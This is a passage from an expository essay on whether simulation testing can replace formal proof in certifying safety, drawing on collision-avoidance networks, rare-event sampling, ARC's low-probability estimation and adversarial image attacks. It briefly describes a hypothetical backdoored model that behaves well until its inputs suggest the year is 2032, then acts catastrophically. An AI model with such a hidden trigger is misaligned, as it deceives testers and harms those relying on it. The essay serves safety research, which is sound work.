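A third case lasts 159 seconds and involves a much slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. From reading this single run, Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause, a finding an engineer can act on.

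Most of the failures had a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also used a finer grid, with 3.7 million cells. This time every trail died out, so the rounded system is safe over that range. The proof took about 32 minutes.

The range can't extend much further down. The rounded system failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and refining the grid revealed a failure of the original networks with the drone flying at 964. This failure is marginal, since the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude and the specification requires at least 500.

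The 32-minute proof doesn't establish that a fast drone is safe in this model, for two reasons. First, the proof covers a rounded version of the system, so the original networks could still fail somewhere between the grid points. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by installing the rounded system instead, though its advisories would usually be slightly worse. Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier. Second, the model checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cover a combined 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say known techniques can extend the analysis to the time between checks, but the published proof doesn't include them.

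### Three hundred million random encounters

Bak and Tran simulated the original, unrounded networks under the same assumptions as the proof. They started the aircraft just out of range of each other and drew the speeds, the headings and the intruder's direction uniformly at random over the full operating range. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters each in level flight, and another hundred with vertical motion.

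| | Level flight | Vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 150 million | 150 million |
| Average near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in a simulated near-collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a near-collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In level flight, random simulation found a near-collision about once in 88,000 encounters, so a single batch was practically certain to show that the system was unsafe. Anyone who only wanted to know whether the system was safe could have found out without attempting a proof, probably in a similar amount of time, though Bak and Tran don't report how long their simulations took.

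With vertical motion, by contrast, all 150 million encounters together produced about seven near-collisions, or one in 21 million. A tester who ran one batch of 1.5 million would have had a 93% chance of seeing none. As with the keypad lock, the upper bound calculated from such a batch (about two near-collisions per million encounters) would have been correct even though the system was unsafe.

The simulated failures were also misleading about where the danger lies. Nearly all of them involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. In level flight, the drone averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the paper's own figures rule that out.) A tester might reasonably conclude from these results that the problem goes away once the drone flies faster than about 500 feet per second.

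The simulations couldn't distinguish the speeds at which the system can fail from those covered by a proof. Drone speeds were uniformly distributed, so about 68 million of the 150 million encounters in each case had a drone flying between 500 and 1,000 feet per second, and about 27 million had one flying between 1,000 and 1,200. None of these encounters produced a failure. Yet the first range contains real failures, at 882 feet per second in level flight and at 964 with vertical motion, while the proof for the rounded system covers the second range.

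How much this matters depends on the specification. Bak and Tran's allows no near-collisions. If it allowed one in ten million encounters drawn this way, both ranges would pass on the simulation evidence alone, and the failures at 882 and 964 would matter little. A drone operator who used the simulations to find the speed at which near-collisions stop would have been wrong by about 500 feet per second.

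### A different million and a half

The batch size of 1.5 million came from an earlier evaluation of the same networks. Bak and Tran's result does not show that this evaluation was wrong, because its purpose was different: to measure how much the system reduced the risk compared with flying without it. As Bak and Tran describe it, the earlier evaluation drew its encounters from statistics of how aircraft actually manoeuvre and added sensor noise. The probability of a near-collision was about one in 10,000. Nobody expected zero, because a faster intruder that manoeuvres with hostile intent can always hit the drone.

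The backward search can't show how much the failures it found matter in real traffic, because it ignores how often each encounter happens. If drones rarely meet aircraft flying seven or more times as fast, most of those failures will hardly affect the risk. A comparison of total collisions can hide cases like the tail chase, since a system that prevents ninety collisions and causes five new ones will still score well. Noise in the simulation also makes it hard to tell whether the sensors or the advisories caused a given near-collision. Bak and Tran's model has perfect sensors, so only the advisories could have caused the failures in their counterexamples.

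### A faster proof that proves less

Bak and Tran also compared their proof with an older one by Julian and Kochenderfer, which covered a different but related system called Horizontal CAS. Horizontal CAS has fewer networks, half as many neurons per layer, and a shorter range. The older proof also fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder, yet it took 227 hours of processor time and divided the problem into 74 million pieces. With the speeds fixed at the same values, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of their larger system safe in 60.6 seconds, using 38,400 cells.

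If all 128 virtual processors were busy for the whole minute, Bak and Tran used about two hours of processor time, which makes the speed-up roughly 100 times. Dividing the two times directly gives more than 13,000, but that compares processor time with elapsed time.

The older method also proves more for the effort it takes. It works forwards from the starting states and over-approximates the states the aircraft can reach, so its proof applies to the networks themselves and not to a rounded copy. It can also allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a pilot who reacts late. It is weaker at finding failures, because a collision it reports may exist only in the approximation and so can't serve as a counterexample.

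A proof is exhaustive only over the range chosen for it, and both of these proofs cover a single pair of speeds. They show that a drone flying at 200 feet per second is safe from an intruder flying at 185, at least in the rounded system. But the simulations showed that drones flying at around 200 feet per second can fail when the intruder is fast.

### Two modes of one program

The cleanest comparisons use tools that can both simulate and check exhaustively, because both methods then run on the same file. Engineers who design protocols for computer networks often describe them in a language called TLA+. Its checker, TLC, can either list every reachable state of such a description or take random walks through it.

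Igor Konnov, who works on tools of this kind, tried both modes on three standard protocols in April 2026 and reported the results in a mailing-list discussion, Davis's *TLC simulation mode* (2026). He measured coverage, the share of reachable states that the random walks visited. The walks reached almost every state of two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to make a change or drop it. On the other two protocols, the exhaustive mode had much better coverage and ran much faster. One of these is for sharing data between readers and writers, and the other, FPaxos, is for reaching agreement when machines fail.

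This is a fairly strong result for exhaustive checking because TLC's random mode is more thorough than a plain random walk. Davis explains that at each step, TLC picks an action at random, generates all the states the action could lead to, and checks every one before moving to one of them at random. The running times are less reliable. Markus Kuppe, who has long worked on TLC, pointed out in the same discussion that recording coverage slows the random mode down, and nobody had measured by how much.

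In *Enhancing Random Walk State Space Exploration*, Pelánek, Hanžl and colleagues examined why random walks cover one protocol and not another, using state spaces from six checking tools. They already knew every state, so they could see exactly what the walks had missed. Coverage ranged from less than 1% of the states to all of them. The walks found new states quickly at first and then almost none, usually once they had taken about ten times as many steps as there were states, and it was pointless to continue after that.

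They found no single property of a state space that predicted how well a walk would do, but they did find that walks spend most of their time revisiting a few states, so the part a walk covers isn't a fair sample of the whole. A small example shows one cause. Suppose two programs run side by side, each takes twenty steps, and a coin flip determines which one moves next. The state of the pair is how many steps each has taken, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 states. A run reaches the state where the first program has finished and the second hasn't started only if the first is chosen twenty times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs. Random runs will therefore tend to miss a bug that shows up only when one program gets far ahead of the other, much as they miss the one bad sequence on the keypad.

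Testers can make up for this by adjusting the odds. Microsoft's engineers do so for the Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for cloud applications that must stay trustworthy even if the machines' operators aren't. Their TLA+ description includes faults, and Kuppe, one of the engineers, explains that the team sets the faults' probabilities by hand because they would otherwise dominate the random runs. The platform's agreement protocol began as a well-known one called Raft, but the engineers changed it so much that they no longer had a proof for it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team also checked the description exhaustively and used automated tests to compare it with the real program. Together, these methods uncovered six subtle bugs before any of them could affect customers.

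### Models that only one method can handle

An exhaustive method could handle all the models so far, which tilts the comparison in its favour. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink Models* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) instead used eleven models from an aerospace and defence company. The company had planted faults in them, based on mistakes its engineers had seen before, and used them to evaluate vendors' tools. One models a complete autopilot for a single-engined aeroplane, along with the aeroplane's movement in three dimensions and the wind.

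The exhaustive checker in the study first has to translate the model into logic. Industrial models often contain code from other companies that nobody can translate, or functions such as sines and exponentials that the logic handles badly. A simulator can run any of these models. For continuous motion in general, no procedure can settle every question. Bak and Tran avoided this problem because their aircraft follow linear equations for a second at a time, which a more realistic aeroplane wouldn't do.

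Nejati and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other and work better in combination. Their tester measured how close each simulated run came to breaking a requirement and then varied the inputs to get closer, rather than drawing them at random. That makes it a much stronger alternative to proof than testing on the 300 million random encounters was.

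## Can simulation that searches for failures take the place of a proof?

Comparing a proof with random sampling understates what simulation can do, because most random runs come nowhere near harm. A tester with some idea of how harm comes about can instead use *directed search*, which steers the simulation towards failures. In good cases, this cuts the number of runs needed from trillions to about a thousand. Directed search has more trouble showing that no failures remain.

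### Making harm common, then correcting for it

A tester who wants to know how often a rare harm occurs can change the model's probabilities so that it occurs often, simulate the changed model, and then give each run a weight that cancels the change. This is *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in the world model and q(x) its probability in the changed model. After N runs of the changed model, the estimate is

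P(harm) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful runs

If sampling from a different distribution, q, makes a run a thousand times as likely, that run gets a weight of one thousandth in the estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that these weights make the estimate correct on average, but a badly chosen q can make it less accurate than plain sampling.

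The hazard level from earlier starts at 1 and does harm at 11. It rises with probability 0.1 and falls with probability 0.9. If the simulation swaps these probabilities, the level tends to climb, and 89% of runs end in harm. Each rise then multiplies a run's weight by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each fall multiplies it by 9. A run that gets from 1 to 11 has exactly ten more rises than falls, so the other factors cancel and every harmful run has the same weight, 9⁻¹⁰.

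The estimate is therefore the share of harmful runs, 89%, times the weight, 9⁻¹⁰, or about 2.5 in 10 billion. With 1,000 runs, it is typically within about 1% of the truth. Plain sampling would need about 31 trillion runs to be as accurate. If harm happens at level 21 instead, the share is still 89% and only the weight changes, so 1,000 runs are still enough.

The weights alone prove that the probability of harm can't exceed 9⁻¹⁰, because the share of harmful runs can't exceed 1. The certificate gave the same bound, and the thousand runs only refine it.

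The same example could include a second route to harm. Before each run, a valve sticks with probability one in a million and does harm whatever the hazard level. The true probability of harm is now about one in a million, nearly 4,000 times higher than before. A tester who doesn't know about the valve swaps the same two probabilities and simulates 1,000 runs. There is a 99.9% chance that the valve sticks in none of them, in which case the estimate is still 2.5 in 10 billion, with a calculated error of about 1%.

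The formula is still correct on average. About one batch in a thousand includes a stuck valve. The run with the stuck valve has a weight of 1, so that batch's estimate jumps to about one in a thousand, a thousand times too high. The errors balance out over many batches, but a tester normally has only one.

Plain sampling is safer here because 1,000 clean runs support only the claim that harm happens in fewer than 3 in 1,000 runs, which is true. Three million plain runs would have a 95% chance of including the stuck valve. A proof has to account for the valve. The certificate is valid only if no step in the model raises the average of V, and the valve raises it from 2.9 in 10 billion to about one in a million, so the proof checker would reject the certificate.

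The valve is easy to spot by reading the toy model, but a large simulator or a neural network could contain something similar that nobody knows about. Arief and colleagues warn about general-purpose methods such as the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts q towards the failures found so far. If the first failures all come by one route, q concentrates on that route, and the usual statistical checks may not show a problem.

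Their remedy is to train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the dangerous inputs, even if it includes some safe ones. Importance sampling then estimates the probability that an input falls in this region, which is at least the probability of harm. A poor classifier can make this figure too high but never too low. The guarantee assumes, roughly, that once the system is unsafe, pushing the inputs further in a dangerous direction never makes it safe again. Someone has to know that this is true, because the samples alone can't establish it.

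### Climbing in stages

*Splitting* keeps the probabilities unchanged and divides the rare event into more likely steps. For the hazard level, the tester starts 10,000 runs at level 1 and counts how many reach level 2 before falling to 0, which is about one in ten. Another 10,000 runs start at level 2, and about one in nine reach level 3 before falling to 0. The tester repeats this up to level 11. Multiplying the ten shares gives an estimate of the probability of harm without any single run having to climb from level 1 to level 11. After 100,000 runs in total, the estimate is typically within about 9% of the true probability.

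Splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and a measure of progress towards harm. It too fails on the valve, because the valve does harm without first raising the level. According to *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), both splitting and the cross-entropy method can give estimates that are too low, with no sign of the error, even when the dangerous inputs have the shape that the classifier relies on.

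### Searching for the likeliest near-collision

Some testers care more about how harm happens than about its exact rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely way for a system to fail. They look for likely failures because a search for any failure usually succeeds, but testers learn little from it. For example, it can find a crash in which an oncoming car swerves into your lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid.

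The method treats the search as a game. At each step of the simulation, an algorithm chooses the random disturbances, such as how each pilot manoeuvres. It earns a large reward if the run ends in a near-collision, and otherwise loses points in proportion to the smallest distance between the aircraft. It also loses points at every step, with larger penalties for less probable disturbances. The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the choices it has tried and uses most of its runs on the branches that have scored well, while occasionally returning to those it has tried less.

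Lee and colleagues used simulation to search for failures in prototypes of ACAS Xa, which tells pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend and is related to the drone system that Bak and Tran studied. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program, so the search had no access to its internals and controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. When they had no advisory, they flew according to a statistical model based on US radar data.

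The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Plain random sampling found none in the same two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. Many failures required an unlikely combination of events, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the seconds before the pilots reacted. In some three-aircraft cases, though, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

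A second experiment ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. The search looked for encounters in which one system failed and the other didn't. Out of 27,000 returned paths in each direction, it found 28 on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Lee and colleagues find this reassuring because it agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. But the evidence about rates comes from the random simulations, because the counts from the search depend on where the algorithm searched.

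### What a failed search shows

The search found no near-collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues state that in such a case, either no near-collision can happen from that starting point or the algorithm missed one. The 3/N bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that runs are independent and follow the world model's own probabilities, whereas a search chooses each run based on the earlier ones.

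If a search has reliably found faults before, finding none is still some evidence that there are none. A tester can plant faults in a system, as the aerospace company in Nejati and colleagues' study did, and see how many the search finds. If it finds 95 out of 100, its failure to find a similar fault elsewhere is good evidence that there isn't one. But it may still be bad at finding other kinds of fault.

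The search also depends on some measure of how close each run came to failure. For two aircraft, this can be the distance between them, so a run that nearly fails helps the search find one that does. There is no such measure for the valve. Running the search for twice as long or on twice as many computers adds more runs, but the valve will still stick in only one run per million unless something steers the search towards that failure.

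### When checked points add up to a proof

Simulation runs can become a proof if the tester also knows how quickly the safety margin can change as the starting conditions change. Suppose the outcome depends only on the starting conditions x, and let g(x) be the safety margin, which for two aircraft could be their closest distance minus the required 500 feet. Suppose also that someone has proved that g changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting conditions. If a simulation from x gives a margin of m, then every starting point closer to x than m/L is safe too.

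One run therefore covers a whole ball of starting conditions. Once the balls cover every possible start, the runs amount to a proof, whether the tester chose them on a grid, at random or by a search. Runs with larger margins cover larger balls, so the tester can space runs widely where margins are large and concentrate them where margins are small.

The difficulty is the number of points. Scale each starting condition to run from 0 to 1, and place the points on an even grid with a spacing of 0.01. That takes 100 points along each dimension, and 100ᵈ points for d dimensions:

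| Dimensions | Points | Time at 100 million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 32,000 years |

The margins must also be larger in ten dimensions. With a point at the centre of each grid cell, the corners are 0.007 away in two dimensions but 0.016 away in ten, so each run must stay more than twice as far from the danger.

L also tends to grow with the length of the runs. If each step can increase a small difference by 10%, a hundred steps can multiply it by nearly 14,000, and the grid has to be that much finer along every dimension.

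L has to come from a proof. A tester could estimate it from the steepest change in margin between neighbouring points, but that could miss a narrow dangerous region between two of them. Sometimes no L exists. With the networks that Bak and Tran studied, a tiny change in position can switch the advisory from a left turn to a right turn, and the closest distance then jumps. This argument could not have covered the gaps in any grid of simulations of the original networks, however fine, but Bak and Tran's rounding avoided the problem.

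### Eleven levels of verifier

Between casual testing and proof there is a range of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random details |
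| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: chooses new inputs according to the system's responses |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: also watches the system's internal states and tries to change them |
| 6 | Would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Combines level 6 with white-box fuzzing, trying the most suspicious areas first |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much it has covered at any given time |
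| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. On the keypad lock, black-box fuzzing does no better than guessing, because the lock shows nothing until the twentieth correct press. White-box fuzzing can read the lock's internal progress counter. Whenever a press raises the counter, the fuzzer keeps that sequence and tries to extend it. Each extension takes four guesses on average, so the fuzzer finds the harmful sequence after about 80 guesses, while a billion random runs would almost certainly miss it.

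That is as good as the exhaustive checker. But once someone repairs the lock, the fuzzer reaches 12 and gets no further, no matter how long it runs. Someone still has to supply the invariant to conclude that the lock is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. A level 7 verifier will cover everything eventually, but all testing stops at some point, and nobody can tell how much it has covered by then. At level 8, the tester can stop after a finite time and know how much is left. Adaptive stress testing falls below the line. The tree search converges on the best path as the number of runs grows without limit, but it gives no figure for how close it is after 2,000. (Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI is more lenient than this line, since it also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit.)

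Level 8 seems a lenient place to draw the line. Its formula measures how much of the state space the verifier has covered, but a small uncovered part can contain all the harm. Testing all but one of the lock's 1.1 trillion sequences might miss the only harmful one. If the world model gives the uncovered part a probability of one in a million, harm is at most that likely, and the result is a level 9 bound. If the model gives no probabilities, as with the keypad, only complete coverage is enough.

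### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Importance sampling, splitting and fuzzing all have to produce a harmful run eventually, which may be impossible. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on the theory of AI safety, give the example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but one can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random, which gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

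In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a more worrying case, a model that behaves well until its inputs convince it that the year is 2032, then does something catastrophic. Testers could fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't guess, such as the president's name, and then looking inside the network. Perhaps one neuron checks the name, two others check something else, and the three together trigger the catastrophe. An analyst could then estimate how often all three would fire, without having to produce an article that makes them fire.

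ARC calls the general problem *low probability estimation*. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and a precisely defined event, the task is to estimate the event's probability when it is too small to estimate by sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the first experiments, on small language models with one, two or four layers. These models read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every possible next token. The "catastrophe" was a chosen token getting the top score. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including random hexadecimal characters and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals.

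For each distribution, the researchers picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values by sampling on a huge scale, but each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, which would usually not be enough to see the target even once. They compared four methods:

- The first importance sampler made individual input tokens more likely if they tended to raise the target's score.
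- The second took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that gave the target a high score. This allowed for tokens that matter only in combination.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* recorded the network's internal activity just before the output and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. With 65,000 records, this gives over 4 billion artificial ones.
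- The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, and read the probability off the tail.

Both importance samplers beat the decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same answer for every token. So the methods that search for examples did best, although ARC had hoped to show the value of looking inside the model. The test also made all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers, which a tester facing a new catastrophe wouldn't have. They made this adjustment before scoring because many estimates were exactly zero, and the scoring rule would have given those an infinite penalty.

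ARC then turned to simpler networks and a bolder conjecture, which Hilton calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, for anything that random sampling can estimate, there should be a method that does at least as well by working out the answer from the network's structure. If the network contains a hidden backdoor, the method may need someone to point it out. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the principle implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

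They show that it works for one kind of network, a plain stack of layers with random weights. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out, layer by layer, how the weights transform it, without running any inputs through the network. The description consists of *cumulants*: the averages, then the variances and correlations, then further terms for how the distribution differs from a bell curve. More terms make the answer more accurate but the calculation longer.

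For high accuracy in wide networks, the method needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. At a width of 256, it was around 1,000 times more efficient with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, the most detailed version started to lose to sampling. (These figures count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor operations take up most of the actual running time.)

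The new method also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,700 random samples. Random sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700.

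None of ARC's methods gives a sound bound. The importance samplers can miss a whole route to the event, as with the valve. The decomposition treats two parts of the network's activity as independent because they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still become extreme together. Wu and colleagues prove theorems about their method, but these bound only its average error over networks with random weights as the width grows, so a particular network can be an exception.

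The cumulant method cuts off a series and relies on the missing terms being small. They usually are in a wide random network, but training makes exceptions likely because it gives the weights structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with networks whose weights an adversary has chosen, and expect both to require knowledge of how the weights came about. To turn the method's estimate into a sound bound, someone would have to prove how large the missing terms can be in the network under test. The hazard-level certificate also needed no simulation, but each step in its argument was an exact calculation or an inequality that holds in its model.

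## Why does optimisation weaken a clean test record more than a proof?

The 3/N bound assumes that the tester fixes a policy before drawing runs at random from the world model. In practice, someone usually picks the policy because it did well in tests, and someone else may pick the inputs it meets in use. Both choices create *optimisation pressure*, which means that selecting things for how well they score on a check favours whatever the check misses. A random test misses rare failures, whereas a proof already covers them.

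### Picking the best of a million

Suppose a company trains a million candidate policies. A thousand of them have a flaw that does harm once in a million runs, and the rest are harmless. The company gives each candidate 100,000 simulation runs and throws out any that do harm.

A flawed policy gets through 100,000 runs without harm about 90.5% of the time, so about 905 of the 1,000 flawed policies pass. All 999,000 harmless policies pass too. If the company picks one of the policies that passed at random, the chance that it is flawed is 905 in 999,905, or about 0.09%. The chance was already only 0.1% before the tests, so a hundred billion runs have hardly changed it.

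But a company that trains a million policies will choose the best performer, not a random one, and a flaw may well improve performance. A delivery robot that skips a slow safety check, for example, saves time on every run and causes harm on one run in a million. Suppose the harmless policies' scores follow a bell curve, and the flawed policies' scores follow the same curve raised by a fixed bonus. If the bonus is one standard deviation, the top-scoring policy that passes the tests is flawed about 7% of the time. That rises to nearly 80% with a bonus of two standard deviations and more than 99% with three.

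Longer tests would catch this flaw. With 10 million runs per candidate, probably none of the thousand would pass. But that takes 10 trillion runs in total, and a flaw that does harm once in a billion runs would still pass 99% of the time. However long the test is, picking the top scorer favours profitable flaws that are slightly too rare for the test to catch.

If the company instead demands a sound proof that a policy never does harm, all 1,000 flawed policies fail, however high they score. The company may also have to reject many harmless policies that nobody can prove safe, and so end up with a slower robot. Optimisation can still find policies that exploit gaps in the proof checker, the specification or the world model, but a policy can't pass just because the harm it does is rare.

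### Used tests and fresh ones

Simulation testing can recover from selection. Once the company has picked a winner, it can leave the winner unchanged and draw three million new runs. If the winner has the flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one of these runs ends in harm. The new runs played no part in the company's choice, so the 3/N bound on how often harm occurs, under the world model's own probabilities, is valid again.

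The old runs can't do this job, as with the workshop that produced only bad policies. If each of the million candidates does harm once in 10,000 runs on average, about 45 will get through 100,000 runs without harm by luck, and the 3/N bound will be wrong for all of them. The bound's 5% allowance for error covers a policy that the tester named in advance, but here the company chose the policies because their runs were clean. A fresh batch of 100,000 runs of any one of them would contain about ten harmful runs.

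If the company fixes its list of candidates before testing, it can correct the bound. To be 95% sure that the bound holds for all million candidates at once, it gives each one a millionth of the 5% allowance for error. This replaces the 3 in 3/N with 16.8, which makes the bound only about six times as large. Any candidate that passes 100,000 runs without harm then does harm in fewer than 17 runs in 100,000, no matter how the company chose it.

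The correction becomes much larger when the candidates aren't on a list. Training adjusts a network's weights, so it effectively selects from all the networks those weights could describe. A network stored in a million bits is one of 2^1,000,000 possibilities, which raises the 3 in the bound's numerator to about 693,000. With 100,000 saved test scenarios, the corrected bound on the probability of harm is about 7, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The danger is real, because a network of that size might memorise safe behaviour for the saved scenarios and do anything elsewhere.

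Even tests on fresh runs become less reliable if the company repeats them until a policy passes. If the winner fails its final test, the company may try the runner-up on a new batch of three million runs, then the next in line. Each flawed policy has a 5% chance of passing, so if the first twenty are all flawed, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. But if the proof checker is sound, a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as reliable as one found on the first.

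### When someone else chooses the inputs

Even fresh runs only bound how often a system fails on inputs that the world model generates. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and an attacker who has a copy of it tries a thousand random inputs a second. The attacker will take about 17 minutes, on average, to find an input that works, and can then use it every time. Failure goes from a one-in-a-million chance to nearly certain, even though the system hasn't changed and the test result was correct. As with the keypad lock, the chance of failure depends on who chooses the input.

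Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a network give the wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, notes that such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

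*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of both random and deliberately chosen changes on the same networks. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories.

| How the network was trained | Correct on unaltered pictures | Still correct after small random changes | Correct after chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
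| On pictures with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| On pictures altered by an attack | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The column for random changes counts only pictures that the network classified correctly before they were changed, while the other columns count all pictures. Training with noise cut failures under random changes from 2.4% to 0.9%, but it did not help against an attacker. The networks in the two lower rows did almost equally well in the random test. Someone who relied on that test would probably choose the noise-trained network, since it does much better on unaltered pictures.

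### Defences that beat the known attacks

Testers can respond by attacking the network themselves. For years, researchers proposed defences and reported that the best known attacks had failed against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from a single machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail, although pictures that could fool the network still existed. Improved attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Under these attacks, six of the seven defences, when used on their own, classified fewer than 10% of pictures correctly.

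This resembles the case of the company with a million policies. Researchers kept the defences that beat the attacks of the day, and a defence can beat an attack by misleading it. The problem recurred with the checks for misleading defences. Athalye and colleagues had published five warning signs of the effect and cautioned that these might not identify every case. Other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some misleading defences don't show these signs.

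The 2018 study left out two defences that came with proofs, so it isn't evidence that proofs survived where tests failed. We can still expect proofs to survive, because if someone has correctly proved that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer, no future attack can find such a change.

Testing by attack has since become more systematic. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, all tested with the same four attacks. These attacks could change each colour value in a picture by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. On average, the networks classified 53.44% of the altered pictures correctly, and the most robust network classified 75.28% correctly. That network was right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures, about six percentage points less than the best ordinary classifier. Each success on an altered picture means only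 that those four attacks failed, so a stronger attack on the same networks and pictures can only lower the robustness figures.

### Proofs about single pictures

A proof's estimate of the smallest change that alters a network's answer can be too low but never too high. One kind of proof reuses the argument that turned spaced-out simulation runs into a proof. There, a known limit on how fast the safety margin changes let each run cover a whole ball of starting conditions. Here, the ball surrounds a picture. The builder designs the network so that a change of size s in the picture changes the list of category scores by at most L × s, where L is a known limit. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a change in the scores is calculated the same way. The gap m between the top score and the runner-up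 can then shrink by at most √2 × L × s, so no change smaller than m/(√2 × L) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.3, that limit is about 0.21. Brau and colleagues explain that calculating it takes a single pass through the network.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best results so far for networks of this type. On CIFAR-10, its largest network gave the correct answer for 81.7% of pictures with a proof that no change of size 0.14 could alter that answer. For changes of size 0.42, the share fell to 55.8%. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, its networks reached 41.2% for changes of size 0.14 and 22.4% for size 1.

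The 81.7% with a proof and the 75.28% without one can't be compared directly, because they involve changes of different sizes. Altering every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 3% adds up to a change of size 1.74, about twelve times as large as 0.14. A closer match is another group of 20 networks in Bunzel's collection, which got 76.36% of pictures right on average under attacks of size up to 0.5. The proofs cover only 55.8% of pictures for a slightly smaller change. Some of that 20-point gap probably arises because the network has to be simple enough to prove things about, and some may be due to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

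The guarantee has two limits. First, it shows only that an answer is stable, which doesn't make it correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about a picture is guaranteed to remain confidently wrong about all the pictures near it. Second, each proof covers only one picture and its surroundings, and the 81.7% is the share of pictures in a test set that have a proof. An attacker who is free to choose the starting picture can choose one that has none.

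Since the calculation takes little compute, a system in use could repeat it for each incoming picture and refuse to act when the guaranteed distance is below a set threshold. An attacker limited to changes smaller than that threshold could then make the system refuse, but couldn't change any answer it acts on.

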